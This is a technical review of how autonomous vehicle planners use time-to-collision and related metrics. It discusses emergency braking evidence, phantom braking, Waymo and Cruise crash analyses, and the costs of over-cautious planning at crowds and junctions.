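The ego vehicle brakes, holds its speed, accelerates and brakes again, and each switch makes its behaviour harder for nearby drivers to anticipate. Some of these choices depend on tiny differences in time-to-collision. In the third second, an error of 0.2 metres per second in the follower's measured speed would reverse the choice. The longest available time-to-collision also falls each time, because the follower is closing on the lead car at 6 metres per second with the ego vehicle between them. The ego vehicle cannot solve this by changing speed. Either the follower has to slow down, or the ego vehicle has to move over once the faster car has passed.

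A planner can reduce the switching by adding a small penalty for departing from its previous plan, though too large a penalty would delay a necessary reaction. Switching also causes trouble when a safety controller takes over from a learned one. Yan and colleagues list instability and sudden jolts among the usual results of switching between different kinds of controller. Their system instead uses up to 11 networks of the same kind and activates only a few at a time, depending on whether the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind are safe.

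### Simulations of TTC overrides

Several research groups have used TTC to override a learned decision. A neural network chooses the action, and a rule replaces it with another when the TTC is too short.

In *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev of Ford trained a network to drive on a simulated three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars. Once a second, the network chose one of 12 combinations of speed change and lane change. A safety check intervened if 3 more seconds at the current closing speed would leave a gap of 15 metres or less. It then braked at 4 metres per second squared if the time-to-collision was 2 seconds or less, braked at 2 metres per second squared if it was between 2 and 3 seconds, and otherwise held the speed. Training always ended in collisions until this check was added, after which the network learned to drive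 well. The check still intervened occasionally after a further 30,000 practice runs.

Ford's check covers more cars for a lane change than for braking. During a lane change, it monitors the car ahead and the cars in front and behind in the target lane, and it can abort the manoeuvre at any of the five one-second steps. It would block the lane change in the motorway example because 12 metres is less than the minimum gap. Before braking, it examines only the car ahead. The simulation could not reveal any harm from this because Nageshrao and colleagues assumed that the other cars would never run into the vehicle in front of them. They reported rewards, speeds and the number of interventions, but did not count conflicts involving third vehicles.

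Nie, Liang and Ohkura (2022), in *Autonomous highway driving using reinforcement learning with safety check system*, tested a safety check that came closer to maximising TTC. When the TTC fell below 3 seconds, the check recalculated it for every possible action and substituted the action with the highest value. The vehicles had to merge from a ramp onto a main road and leave again by an exit. The simple version had four autonomous vehicles and six ordinary ones, and the hard version had eight of each plus an obstacle in the main lane.

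This is more careful than the basic rule in two ways. The check calculates TTC for steady speed, acceleration and deceleration, so two cars close together at the same speed no longer look perfectly safe. The autonomous vehicle in most danger also chooses first and broadcasts its new lane and speed, and the others then take that choice into account.

The figures below are averages over ten training runs, with the same learning method and the same TTC-based input throughout.

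| Task | Safety check | Collisions | Vehicles reaching the goal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Off | 1.41 | 2.33 of 4 | 28.1 m/s |
| Simple | On | 0.47 | 3.1 of 4 | 27.8 m/s |
| Hard | Off | 3.0 | 4.8 of 8 | 23.0 m/s |
| Hard | On | 1.4 | 6.3 of 8 | 27.1 m/s |

The check cut collisions by two thirds in the simple task and by about half in the hard one, with little or no loss of speed. Choosing the action with the highest TTC therefore does not have to make driving worse overall. In these tasks, however, the check acted only when the TTC was already short, which is when the metric is most informative, and the autonomous vehicles knew one another's intentions. A vehicle surrounded by human drivers would not know theirs.

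Nie and colleagues also tried thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds in the hard task. Collisions were lowest at 3 seconds and rose as the threshold increased beyond that. The researchers attribute the rise to replacing the learned action too early, since a situation with a TTC of 7 or 9 seconds is still fairly safe. The result also fits the concern that ranking actions by long TTC values is unreliable, but the cause remains uncertain because they trained a separate controller for each threshold.

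The study counted collisions but did not separate out any caused by an override, and it did not report near misses with third vehicles. In one illustrated sequence, an autonomous vehicle moves left to avoid another merging from the ramp. The merge succeeds, but the results do not show whether such moves forced anyone in the left lane to brake.

An aborted lane change can create a conflict too. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) simulated two autonomous cars moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides, each with a human-driven car behind it. One autonomous car could detect the other's intention once they were close enough. After an average reaction delay of 0.6 seconds, it calculated the TTC and turned back if the value was 10 seconds or less.

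Zaker and colleagues chose the conditions so that the cars would crash if neither was aware of the other. Awareness reduced the estimated crash probability to 1.9 in 10,000, and extending the distance at which it began by about 10 per cent reduced the probability further, to 5.4 in 10 million. Both figures cover only collisions between the two autonomous cars. The human driver behind the car that turned back might already have begun to close the space it had left, and the estimates do not include a collision between those two.

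Checking further ahead would catch some of these secondary conflicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) combined a minimum-gap rule with a learned module that predicts later states, and penalised actions that would lead to a near miss or a collision. In simulation, the policy did better with this module than without it. On the road, the benefit of a longer forecast depends on how well it predicts other drivers' reactions.

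### Choosing the action that leaves the most ways out

Another approach scores an action by the escape manoeuvres it would leave available to the ego vehicle if another road user changed speed or course.

*A Novel Method to Evaluate the Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles* presents such a measure, which Every, Barickman and colleagues developed at the American road-safety regulator NHTSA and the Transportation Research Center. They intended it for testing vehicles, but a planner could apply the same calculation to its candidate actions. The method lists the combinations of braking, accelerating and steering that each vehicle could physically carry out, and predicts where each combination would take it. The results go into a grid with one row for each action the other vehicle might take and one column for each action the ego vehicle might take. A marked cell means that the pair of actions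 ends in a collision.

If all the cells in a row are marked, the other driver has an action that the ego vehicle cannot escape. Every and colleagues call this a critical interaction because the outcome depends on the other driver. If the whole grid is marked, a collision is imminent whatever either vehicle does.

In the first example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 20. Both can brake at 8.8 metres per second squared. The method classes the situation as critical once the gap has shrunk to 34 metres. Neither the TTC nor the required braking would normally cause alarm at that point. The TTC is still 3.4 seconds, and the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared to avoid the car ahead if that car keeps its speed.

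The published threshold seems to come slightly too early because its formula treats the car ahead as still decelerating after it has stopped, the same flaw Wang and colleagues found in enhanced TTC. If the car instead stays where it stopped, the situation becomes critical at a gap of about 28 metres and a TTC of 2.8 seconds. The idea still holds with this corrected threshold.

Two cars driving parallel at the same speed have an infinite time-to-collision (TTC), even if they are close enough for a sudden swerve to cause a crash. *Time-to-Collision-Aware Lane-Change Strategy Based on Potential Field and Cubic Polynomial* criticises a common planning method for bringing the ego vehicle parallel and close to another car, which is dangerous if that car suddenly steers. Every and colleagues calculated a case with both cars travelling at 30 metres per second, their centrelines 3.7 metres apart,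 and the other car able to swerve twice as sharply as the ego vehicle. If the other car swerved towards the ego vehicle, they would collide after about 1 second, even if the ego vehicle steered away as hard as it could.

To rank its actions, a planner can use the metric proposed by Hegde (2019) in *A Metric to Quantify the Hazard Avoidance Capability of Vehicles*, which is the share of reachable space that is still free of collisions. The method predicts which states the vehicle could reach, samples them, predicts onward from each sample, and removes every trajectory that hits something. The vehicle's avoidance capability is the area covered by the remaining trajectories divided by the area covered by all the trajectories, including those removed. A high share also provides some tolerance for error, because a small steering or braking error can cause a collision when only one narrow escape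 path remains.

A simplified version of the idea can score the motorway example. In this version, the ego vehicle stays in its lane after the first second and can apply any constant acceleration between −6 and +2 metres per second squared, while the other cars keep their speeds. The table gives the share of that range that avoids collisions with the cars ahead and behind.

| Action in the first second | Smallest TTC | Safe share over the next 3 s | Safe share over the next 5 s |
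|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 5 s | 69% | 14% |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 2.75 s | 21% | 12% |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 6 s | 50% | 14% |
| Change lane | 1.4 s | 3% | 3% |

The lane change scores even worse on the escape measure than on minimum TTC, because afterwards the ego vehicle can avoid the car behind only by accelerating almost as hard as it can. Over 3 seconds, though, keeping speed scores better than gentle braking, and over 5 seconds the two score the same. The result depends on how far ahead the planner looks and which manoeuvres it counts. The measure also gives an emergency stop the same weight as a slight lift of the accelerator. To address this, Every and colleagues also measure what fraction of the vehicle's available grip the gentlest successful escape would use.

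Computing time is a serious obstacle. Hegde's version for braking and accelerating alone took 0.38 seconds to look 2.5 seconds ahead. Adding steering raised this to almost 11 seconds, more than 100 times what PDM-Closed needs for a complete planning pass. The grid of Every and colleagues also grows quickly with traffic. With 25 possible actions per vehicle and four other vehicles, it has 390,625 rows. In Hegde's simulations, the version without steering behaved much like the brake threat number when the obstacle was stationary, but its value changed in sudden steps when the obstacle was moving.

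Faster computers and coarser sampling could reduce the delay, but the planner must also decide which actions by others to prepare for. A car in the next lane could always swerve into the ego vehicle, so a planner that required an escape from all physically possible manoeuvres could hardly drive beside other traffic. Every and colleagues propose weighting each action by the probability that a driver would choose it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety instead specifies in advance which behaviour the vehicle must allow for, and requires evasive action only where this would not cause another collision.

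## What has happened on public roads when vehicles braked or manoeuvred to avoid harm?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widespread case of a vehicle using something like time-to-collision to choose an action. Cameras and radar track the road ahead, and the system brakes if it predicts a crash and the driver has not responded. It brakes when the predicted time to a collision is short, but does not compare possible actions to find the one that makes that time longest. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted AEB to at least 95 per cent of their American vehicles, according to the Reuters report *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, published by Boursorama. Researchers can therefore evaluate it using data from millions of real crashes.

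### Emergency braking and rear-end crashes

The largest American analysis is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the regulator NHTSA pool their data. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023.

PARTS did not know how far each vehicle had driven, so it compared two kinds of crash. In a striking crash the vehicle runs into the one ahead, which AEB should prevent. In a struck crash another vehicle runs into its back, and PARTS assumed that AEB has no effect on these. The number of struck crashes then serves as a measure of how much each group of vehicles was exposed to traffic:

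Effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

PARTS estimated that AEB cut striking crashes by 49 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as driver age, weather and speed limit. The figure rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023. Every vehicle with AEB also had a forward collision warning, so some of the benefit comes from drivers who braked when they heard the alert. The estimated reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was only 9 per cent.

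If AEB makes a car stop more sharply and more drivers run into the back of it as a result, the assumption about struck crashes is wrong and the method cannot detect the increase. The method also overstates how much AEB reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead, because the extra struck crashes make the equipped cars look as if they had been more exposed to traffic. The table shows the size of this effect for some invented increases in struck crashes, assuming that cars without AEB have 100 crashes of each kind.

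| Assumed rise in struck crashes | Actual cut in striking crashes | Striking and struck crashes together (200 without AEB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 151 |
| 10% | 44% | 166 |
| 20% | 39% | 181 |
| 32% | 33% | 199 |

Crashes in which a vehicle is hit from behind would have to rise by about a third to cancel the reduction in crashes where it hits the vehicle ahead. PARTS counted only two-vehicle crashes, so it left out pile-ups, including those in which a car brakes for the vehicle ahead and is then hit from behind and pushed forward.

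A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, avoids that assumption. It counted how often pickup trucks ran into other vehicles per year of registration, using crashes from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. AEB cut that rate by 43 per cent, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. A rise in crashes in which the AEB vehicle was hit could not have inflated this figure. Because the figure is close to the PARTS estimate for older models, a very large hidden rise is less likely, though pickups are not typical cars and their owners may drive differently. Neither result measures how often other drivers hit a vehicle that has AEB.

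### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when the system brakes for a danger that isn't there. Land Line, a trade publication for truckers, reports in *NHTSA* that truck drivers have told regulators of false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. These two triggers probably involve different errors. Mistaking a shadow for an object is a failure of perception. A guardrail is a real object, and the system may have measured its position correctly but predicted the wrong path for the truck.

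Suppose a truck is travelling at 25 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 300 metres, and the guardrail is 3 metres outside its path. A straight line from the front of the truck meets the rail after about 42 metres. A system that assumes the truck will continue straight therefore calculates a time to collision (TTC) of 1.7 seconds. That is short enough to justify hard braking, even though the truck will not touch the rail if the driver follows the road.

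False alarms are also hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. If a vehicle passes 10,000 harmless bridges, signs and barriers for each real emergency, and wrongly brakes for one in 5,000 of them, it will brake needlessly twice for each real emergency. Developers can require stronger evidence before the system brakes, but it will then react later, or not at all, in some real emergencies.

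NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking on Freightliner Cascadia trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints that the trucks had braked with no obstacle on the road. The investigation covered about 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022 (Schremmer, 2023, *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles*). Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. According to Land Line, NHTSA did not report any crashes caused by the false braking, and the investigation was still open in late November 2026. Land Line also mentions a recent recall by the truck maker Paccar over its automatic emergency brakes.

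Eighteen complaints amount to about one for every 14,000 trucks. This figure can't be used as the rate of false braking, because drivers may not report an event that ended safely and the complaints don't include how far the trucks had travelled. The complaints were serious enough to investigate, but that doesn't establish that the trucks have a defect.

The braking decision is also harder for heavy trucks. Lewie Pugh of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association told a House committee in 2024 that every load changes how a truck has to stop, and that the liquid in a tanker moves around as the truck brakes. Starting to brake at a point that suits one load may therefore be too late for another.

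### How FMVSS No. 127 tests both errors

The American standard for emergency braking in cars is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It applies to new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, so it does not cover trucks like the Freightliners. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) lists its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically when a crash is imminent with a vehicle at up to 90 miles per hour, or with a pedestrian at up to 45, although the car need not avoid every crash at those speeds.

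The standard also tests for needless braking. In one test the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes at roadworks, and in another it drives between two parked vehicles. The system fails only if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking, about 2.5 metres per second squared. Neither test reproduces the shadows and curved guardrails that truck drivers describe.

The 62-mile-per-hour requirement shows how the two errors are linked. At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. At half the speed, 0.9 seconds is enough. A driver can swerve by a car's width in roughly 0.9 seconds. At 62 miles per hour, the system therefore has to brake while an attentive driver could still be about to steer round the obstacle, so some of its braking will be needless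 even with perfect sensors.

Carmakers have opposed the standard partly on these grounds. John Bozzella, president of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically. The group sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

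On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for mandatory automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. It said preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). The existing deadlines stay in force unless NHTSA finalises the change. Safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary (CollisionWeek, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*).

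In the tests, the 2025 models sometimes failed to prevent a collision, while Bozzella, on the carmakers' behalf, warns of cars that brake when they should not. Developers could prevent those collisions by making the system brake earlier, but without better sensors and predictions this would also cause more unnecessary braking. NHTSA has also asked for evidence on whether unexpected braking poses a significant safety risk, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

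### How often other drivers hit autonomous vehicles from behind

An autonomous vehicle makes all of its own braking decisions, not just those in the last second or two before a crash. The best comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by the IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles that humans drove in the same areas and years. Both totals exclude motorways.

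Companies had to report even trivial contacts with their autonomous vehicles until NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, whereas human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes, involving Waymo and other operators, and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would or might have reported. The table gives the resulting crash rates for Waymo's driverless vehicles. The rear-end rates cover only two-vehicle crashes.

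| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo ÷ human (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| All types | 1.28 (64 crashes) | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

Waymo's vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven vehicles, but this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. The data do not show that Waymo's vehicles are hit from behind more often than human-driven ones.

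*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used the same federal reports but covered every operator, including those that do not publish their mileage. In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another driver struck them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The Waymo rates suggest that the imbalance arises mostly because driverless vehicles so rarely hit the vehicle in front. Without those rates, the ratio could be read as evidence that they brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

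Jang also considered whether abrupt braking could distort the ratio. The autonomous vehicles were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven vehicles, and Jang concludes that the data do not show such a distortion. This evidence is weak because a driver who follows too closely may hit a braking car before it has stopped, so sharp braking could also lower the stationary share.

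The striking vehicle is not always the one most to blame. Teoh and colleagues judged who had contributed most to each crash, and 53 of the crashes they kept, across all companies, were rear-end crashes. The autonomous vehicle was the striking vehicle in about 6 per cent of these and the likely main contributor in 13 per cent, so in at least four crashes the researchers thought it had probably contributed most even though it was not the striking vehicle. They had to rely on accounts written by the companies, which can influence how a reader assigns the roles. When Jang had a language model read such accounts, it identified the autonomous vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that it was.

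Differences in where and when the vehicles drove could also explain part of Waymo's advantage. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Mileage was not available by speed limit or time of day, so the comparison could not correct for these differences. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could.

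The comparison is also dated. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), more than three times the distance in the IIHS study. Crashes from the additional miles should narrow the interval for being hit from behind.

Driving more miles will not show whether the braking was necessary, because a crash report may record that the vehicle slowed and was hit from behind, but not whether it slowed for a child or for a shadow. Needless braking that ends without a crash does not appear in the crash files. To measure needless braking, researchers would need the vehicles' own records of every hard stop, including what the software had detected and how close the driver behind was.

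### Benefits in front against harm behind

For Waymo, the reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead clearly outweighs any increase in being hit from behind. Its vehicles had about 0.39 fewer crashes per million miles with the vehicle ahead than human drivers. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, other drivers would hit them from behind in only about 0.01 more crashes per million miles. But these figures compare Waymo's driving as a whole with human driving, so they don't isolate the effect of braking. A robotaxi that is never distracted by a phone and keeps a generous gap would hit fewer vehicles even if it sometimes braked needlessly.

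AEB probably has a net benefit in ordinary cars too, since crashes in which the car is struck would have to rise by about a third to offset the gain. The evidence is less direct, because PARTS assumed that these crashes do not rise at all.

The same number of crashes can cause different amounts of harm. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (2026) examined 2,273 two-vehicle rear-end crashes from one state and found that injuries were more common in the struck vehicle than in the striking one. Suppose a car brakes in time to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, and the driver behind then hits it at a similar speed. There is still one crash, but the people most likely to be hurt are now those in the car that braked. If the car braked for a pedestrian instead, being hit from behind is a much better outcome than hitting the pedestrian, because a person on foot has no protection.

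AEB's average benefit also does not justify making it brake more readily. AEB acts when a crash is seconds away at most, so many of its interventions prevent real collisions. If developers set it to act earlier, each additional intervention would be less likely to prevent a crash but would carry much the same risk of being hit from behind. The crash studies compare vehicles with and without AEB, so they cannot show when more braking would do more harm than good.

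### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Protective actions other than braking can also cause harm. Many autonomous vehicles are designed to pull over after a crash so that they do not stay stopped in traffic. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over after a crash while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reviewed the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that a human-driven car in the adjacent lane, one car length ahead, hit the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's sensors detected that impact, and the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. Exponent concluded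 that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

The robotaxi then lost track of her. Most of her body was out of view of its laser scanner, and the left wheel ran over her before the vehicle stopped. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports from Exponent's review that the vehicle could have stayed where it was. Instead it moved forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and dragged her. Fortune (2024) reports that this caused severe injuries.

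Exponent identified three errors in what the software believed about the situation:

- It classified the impact as a side collision when it was a frontal one.
- It did not recognise that the vehicle was already in the lane next to the kerb.
- It did not classify or track the woman, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop and the software briefly detected her legs.

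The sensors were working properly, and these errors were failures of perception and of locating the vehicle on the road. Pulling over was a reasonable response to the software's data, which indicated that the vehicle had suffered a glancing blow, was standing in a traffic lane and had nobody in its way. As with the motorbike in York's example, the planner could not account for a person missing from its data, and any TTC calculated for the pullover would have been infinite.

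The choice of action was still a separate failure. The software had detected a pedestrian immediately before the impact but could not locate her afterwards. A more cautious design would treat a person who disappears in a collision as possibly under the vehicle, and would prevent the vehicle from moving until somebody had checked. This rule does not require perfect perception, because it applies when the software cannot locate the person.

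A simple comparison of expected harm leads to the same conclusion. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the vehicle, H the harm from dragging them, and h the harm from staying in the lane, including the risk that another driver runs into the stationary vehicle. Staying is better whenever

p × H > h

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for a few minutes, the vehicle should stay put whenever the chance that moving would drag someone exceeds 0.1 per cent. A planner that uses only one description of the crash, here a side impact with nobody nearby, in effect treats that chance as zero.

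The commissioned findings call for some caution because Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out. This matters most for the conclusion that the first impact was unavoidable, which favours the company. There is less reason to doubt the findings about the three software errors, since they don't favour the company.

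Cruise first told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and did not disclose that the car had then dragged her, according to Fortune. California suspended the company's permit for driverless vehicles on 24 October. Such omissions can also make crash statistics less reliable, because NHTSA's files on autonomous vehicles depend on what operators choose to describe.

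## What does caution cost in delay and blocked traffic?

The Cruise robotaxi would have done far less harm if it had stayed where it stopped. But a vehicle that always stays put is useless, and if a planner's only objective is safety, nothing in that objective favours moving.

### Why no moving action beats parking

A car parked off the road never approaches anything, so its time to collision (TTC) and time headway are infinite and its required deceleration is zero. A moving car can match those values only while nothing is in its path, and it can never beat them. A planner that maximises TTC will therefore never score driving above parking. One that minimises collision probability will choose parking as soon as its forecast for driving includes any chance of a crash. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) mentions the extreme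 case of a vehicle that never leaves the garage.

A penalty for delay gets the car moving only if the planner looks far enough ahead. Suppose a car is waiting to pull out of a side road. Each second of delay adds a penalty of 1 unit, a crash adds 10 million units, and pulling out always carries a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The expected penalty for going now is therefore 10 units. A planner that looks 4 seconds ahead, the length of PDM-Closed's proposals, counts only 4 units for waiting, so the car waits. The planner makes the same comparison at every later decision, so the car never leaves. A planner that looks 15 seconds ahead would count 15 units for waiting and go at once.

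A larger penalty for delay would also get the car moving, but if developers set it too high, crashing can score better than staying parked.

### The freezing robot problem

Even with a sensible penalty for delay, a planner will stop if its forecasts make every path forward look dangerous. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem. It happens once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, even though a usable path typically exists.

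One cause is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Suppose a planner assumes a pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line, with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres per second in sideways speed. After 1 second, the pedestrian is about 95 per cent likely to be within 0.8 metres of that line. After 5 seconds, the margin is 4 metres on each side, so one pedestrian blocks a strip 8 metres wide. With several pedestrians, the strips overlap and cover all the available space. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

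Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that forecasting each person's path more precisely is not enough to keep a robot moving through a crowd. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk, the robot would have to fit into the space those fixed paths left, and that space shrinks as the crowd grows until no acceptable path remains. People walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go all the way round them, even if they would willingly let it through.

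This argument applies to forecasts that ignore the robot's effect on people. A truly perfect forecast would include people seeing the robot and moving apart. Pedestrians get through crowds because they make room for one another, so Trautman predicts all the paths jointly and treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The probability of a set of paths is proportional to the product of the individual path probabilities, multiplied by an interaction factor for every pair at every time step:

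Interaction factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much space they keep, and α sets how strongly the formula penalises closeness. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, 0.40 when they are h apart, and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. The factor makes sets of paths in which people collide very improbable, while sets in which everyone shifts a little remain likely. The robot follows its own path from the most probable set.

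Trautman tested this in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. He collected 488 runs over several months. He followed the robot, stopped it if a collision seemed imminent, and counted the runs he stopped as unsafe. Of the 126 runs with independent forecasts, 63 per cent were unsafe, compared with 19 per cent of the 108 runs with joint forecasts.

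The planner with independent forecasts often tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to keep from hitting them. Its excessive caution about people therefore made it less safe. Another planner, which drove straight ahead and controlled only its speed, froze and could not get through crowds that averaged more than 0.55 people per square metre. Human operators steering the robot by remote control outperformed every planner.

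Even the joint planner was almost always unsafe above 0.8 people per square metre. The unsafe counts depend partly on Trautman's judgement of when to intervene. He also used overhead cameras, which give a better view than sensors on the robot. *Frozone* (2020) criticises several other remedies for freezing because their tests used fixed cameras or simulations and left out problems such as the loss of sensor data as a robot moves.

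Merging into dense traffic poses a similar problem, because a suitable gap may appear only if the driver behind makes room. But a wrong guess about that driver is much more dangerous. The dining-hall robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and could stop almost instantly, while a car at 15 metres per second needs about 19 metres to stop, even if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

### A seven-minute wait to turn left

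A planner may also make a vehicle wait because its sensors' view is blocked. Shetty and colleagues modelled an autonomous vehicle turning left across oncoming traffic at a signalled junction with no separate left-turn phase. A queue of vehicles waiting to turn the other way hides the oncoming through lane.

They first calculated when the turn would be safe whatever was coming. In their junction, a hidden driver first sees the turning vehicle from 12 metres away, and can stop in time only if

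v² ≤ 2a × (12 − v × ρ)

where v is the oncoming car's speed, a its braking and ρ the driver's reaction time. With a quick reaction of 0.7 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is 17 miles per hour. Most through traffic is faster than that, so the vehicle cannot guarantee a safe turn.

Shetty and colleagues then allowed the vehicle to accept some risk. They estimated 1.4 collisions per 100,000 turns at the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this kind. An earlier study had found about 1,490 conflicts for each collision, so the acceptable chance of a conflict is about 2.1 per cent per turn. If oncoming cars travel at 25 miles per hour, the vehicle stays below that limit only if they pass less than about once every 48 seconds on average.

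The vehicle does not know how busy the hidden lane is, so it has to watch for cars coming through. To have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking a busy lane for a quiet one, it must see no cars for 443 seconds, which is more than seven minutes, or several cycles of the traffic lights. Even if only one car came through every five minutes on average, fewer than a quarter of periods that long would be empty.

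The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the vehicle accepted a 1 in 20 chance of misjudging the lane, the wait would fall to about 144 seconds. A fleet could also use past traffic counts for the junction instead of starting with no information. The waiting-time formula also leaves out a driver's ability to edge forward to see round the queue. The model shows how slow a very cautious rule can become, but it does not measure autonomous vehicles' actual waits.

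Shetty and colleagues recommend using roadside sensors to tell vehicles about traffic they cannot see. For through traffic at 30 miles per hour, a sensor 56 metres from the crossing point would detect an oncoming car early enough for even a slow-reacting driver to respond to a warning. Vehicles would wait less without taking more risk, but every junction with hidden traffic would need the equipment. The researchers doubt that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which aims to keep driving useful as well as safe, can handle hidden traffic without greatly reducing throughput.

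### Longer gaps at stop signs

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) uses real-road recordings from Waymo and Lyft test vehicles. It compares about 2,600 encounters in which two vehicles crossed or merged at junctions with a stop sign on every approach. The table gives averages for crossing paths. The gap is the post-encroachment time. Required braking is the highest deceleration the second vehicle would have needed to stop before the crossing point, measured while the first vehicle was still approaching or crossing.

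| Order of passing | Gap, Waymo data | Gap, Lyft data | Required braking, Waymo data | Required braking, Lyft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| Human, then autonomous | 5.33 s | 7.35 s | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |
| Autonomous, then human | 3.83 s | 3.85 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |

When the autonomous vehicle went second at a junction, it left a longer gap than a human driver would have, by about 1.3 seconds for Waymo and 2.7 seconds for Lyft. If every vehicle in a steady queue left a gap like Lyft's, the junction would handle roughly a third fewer vehicles an hour.

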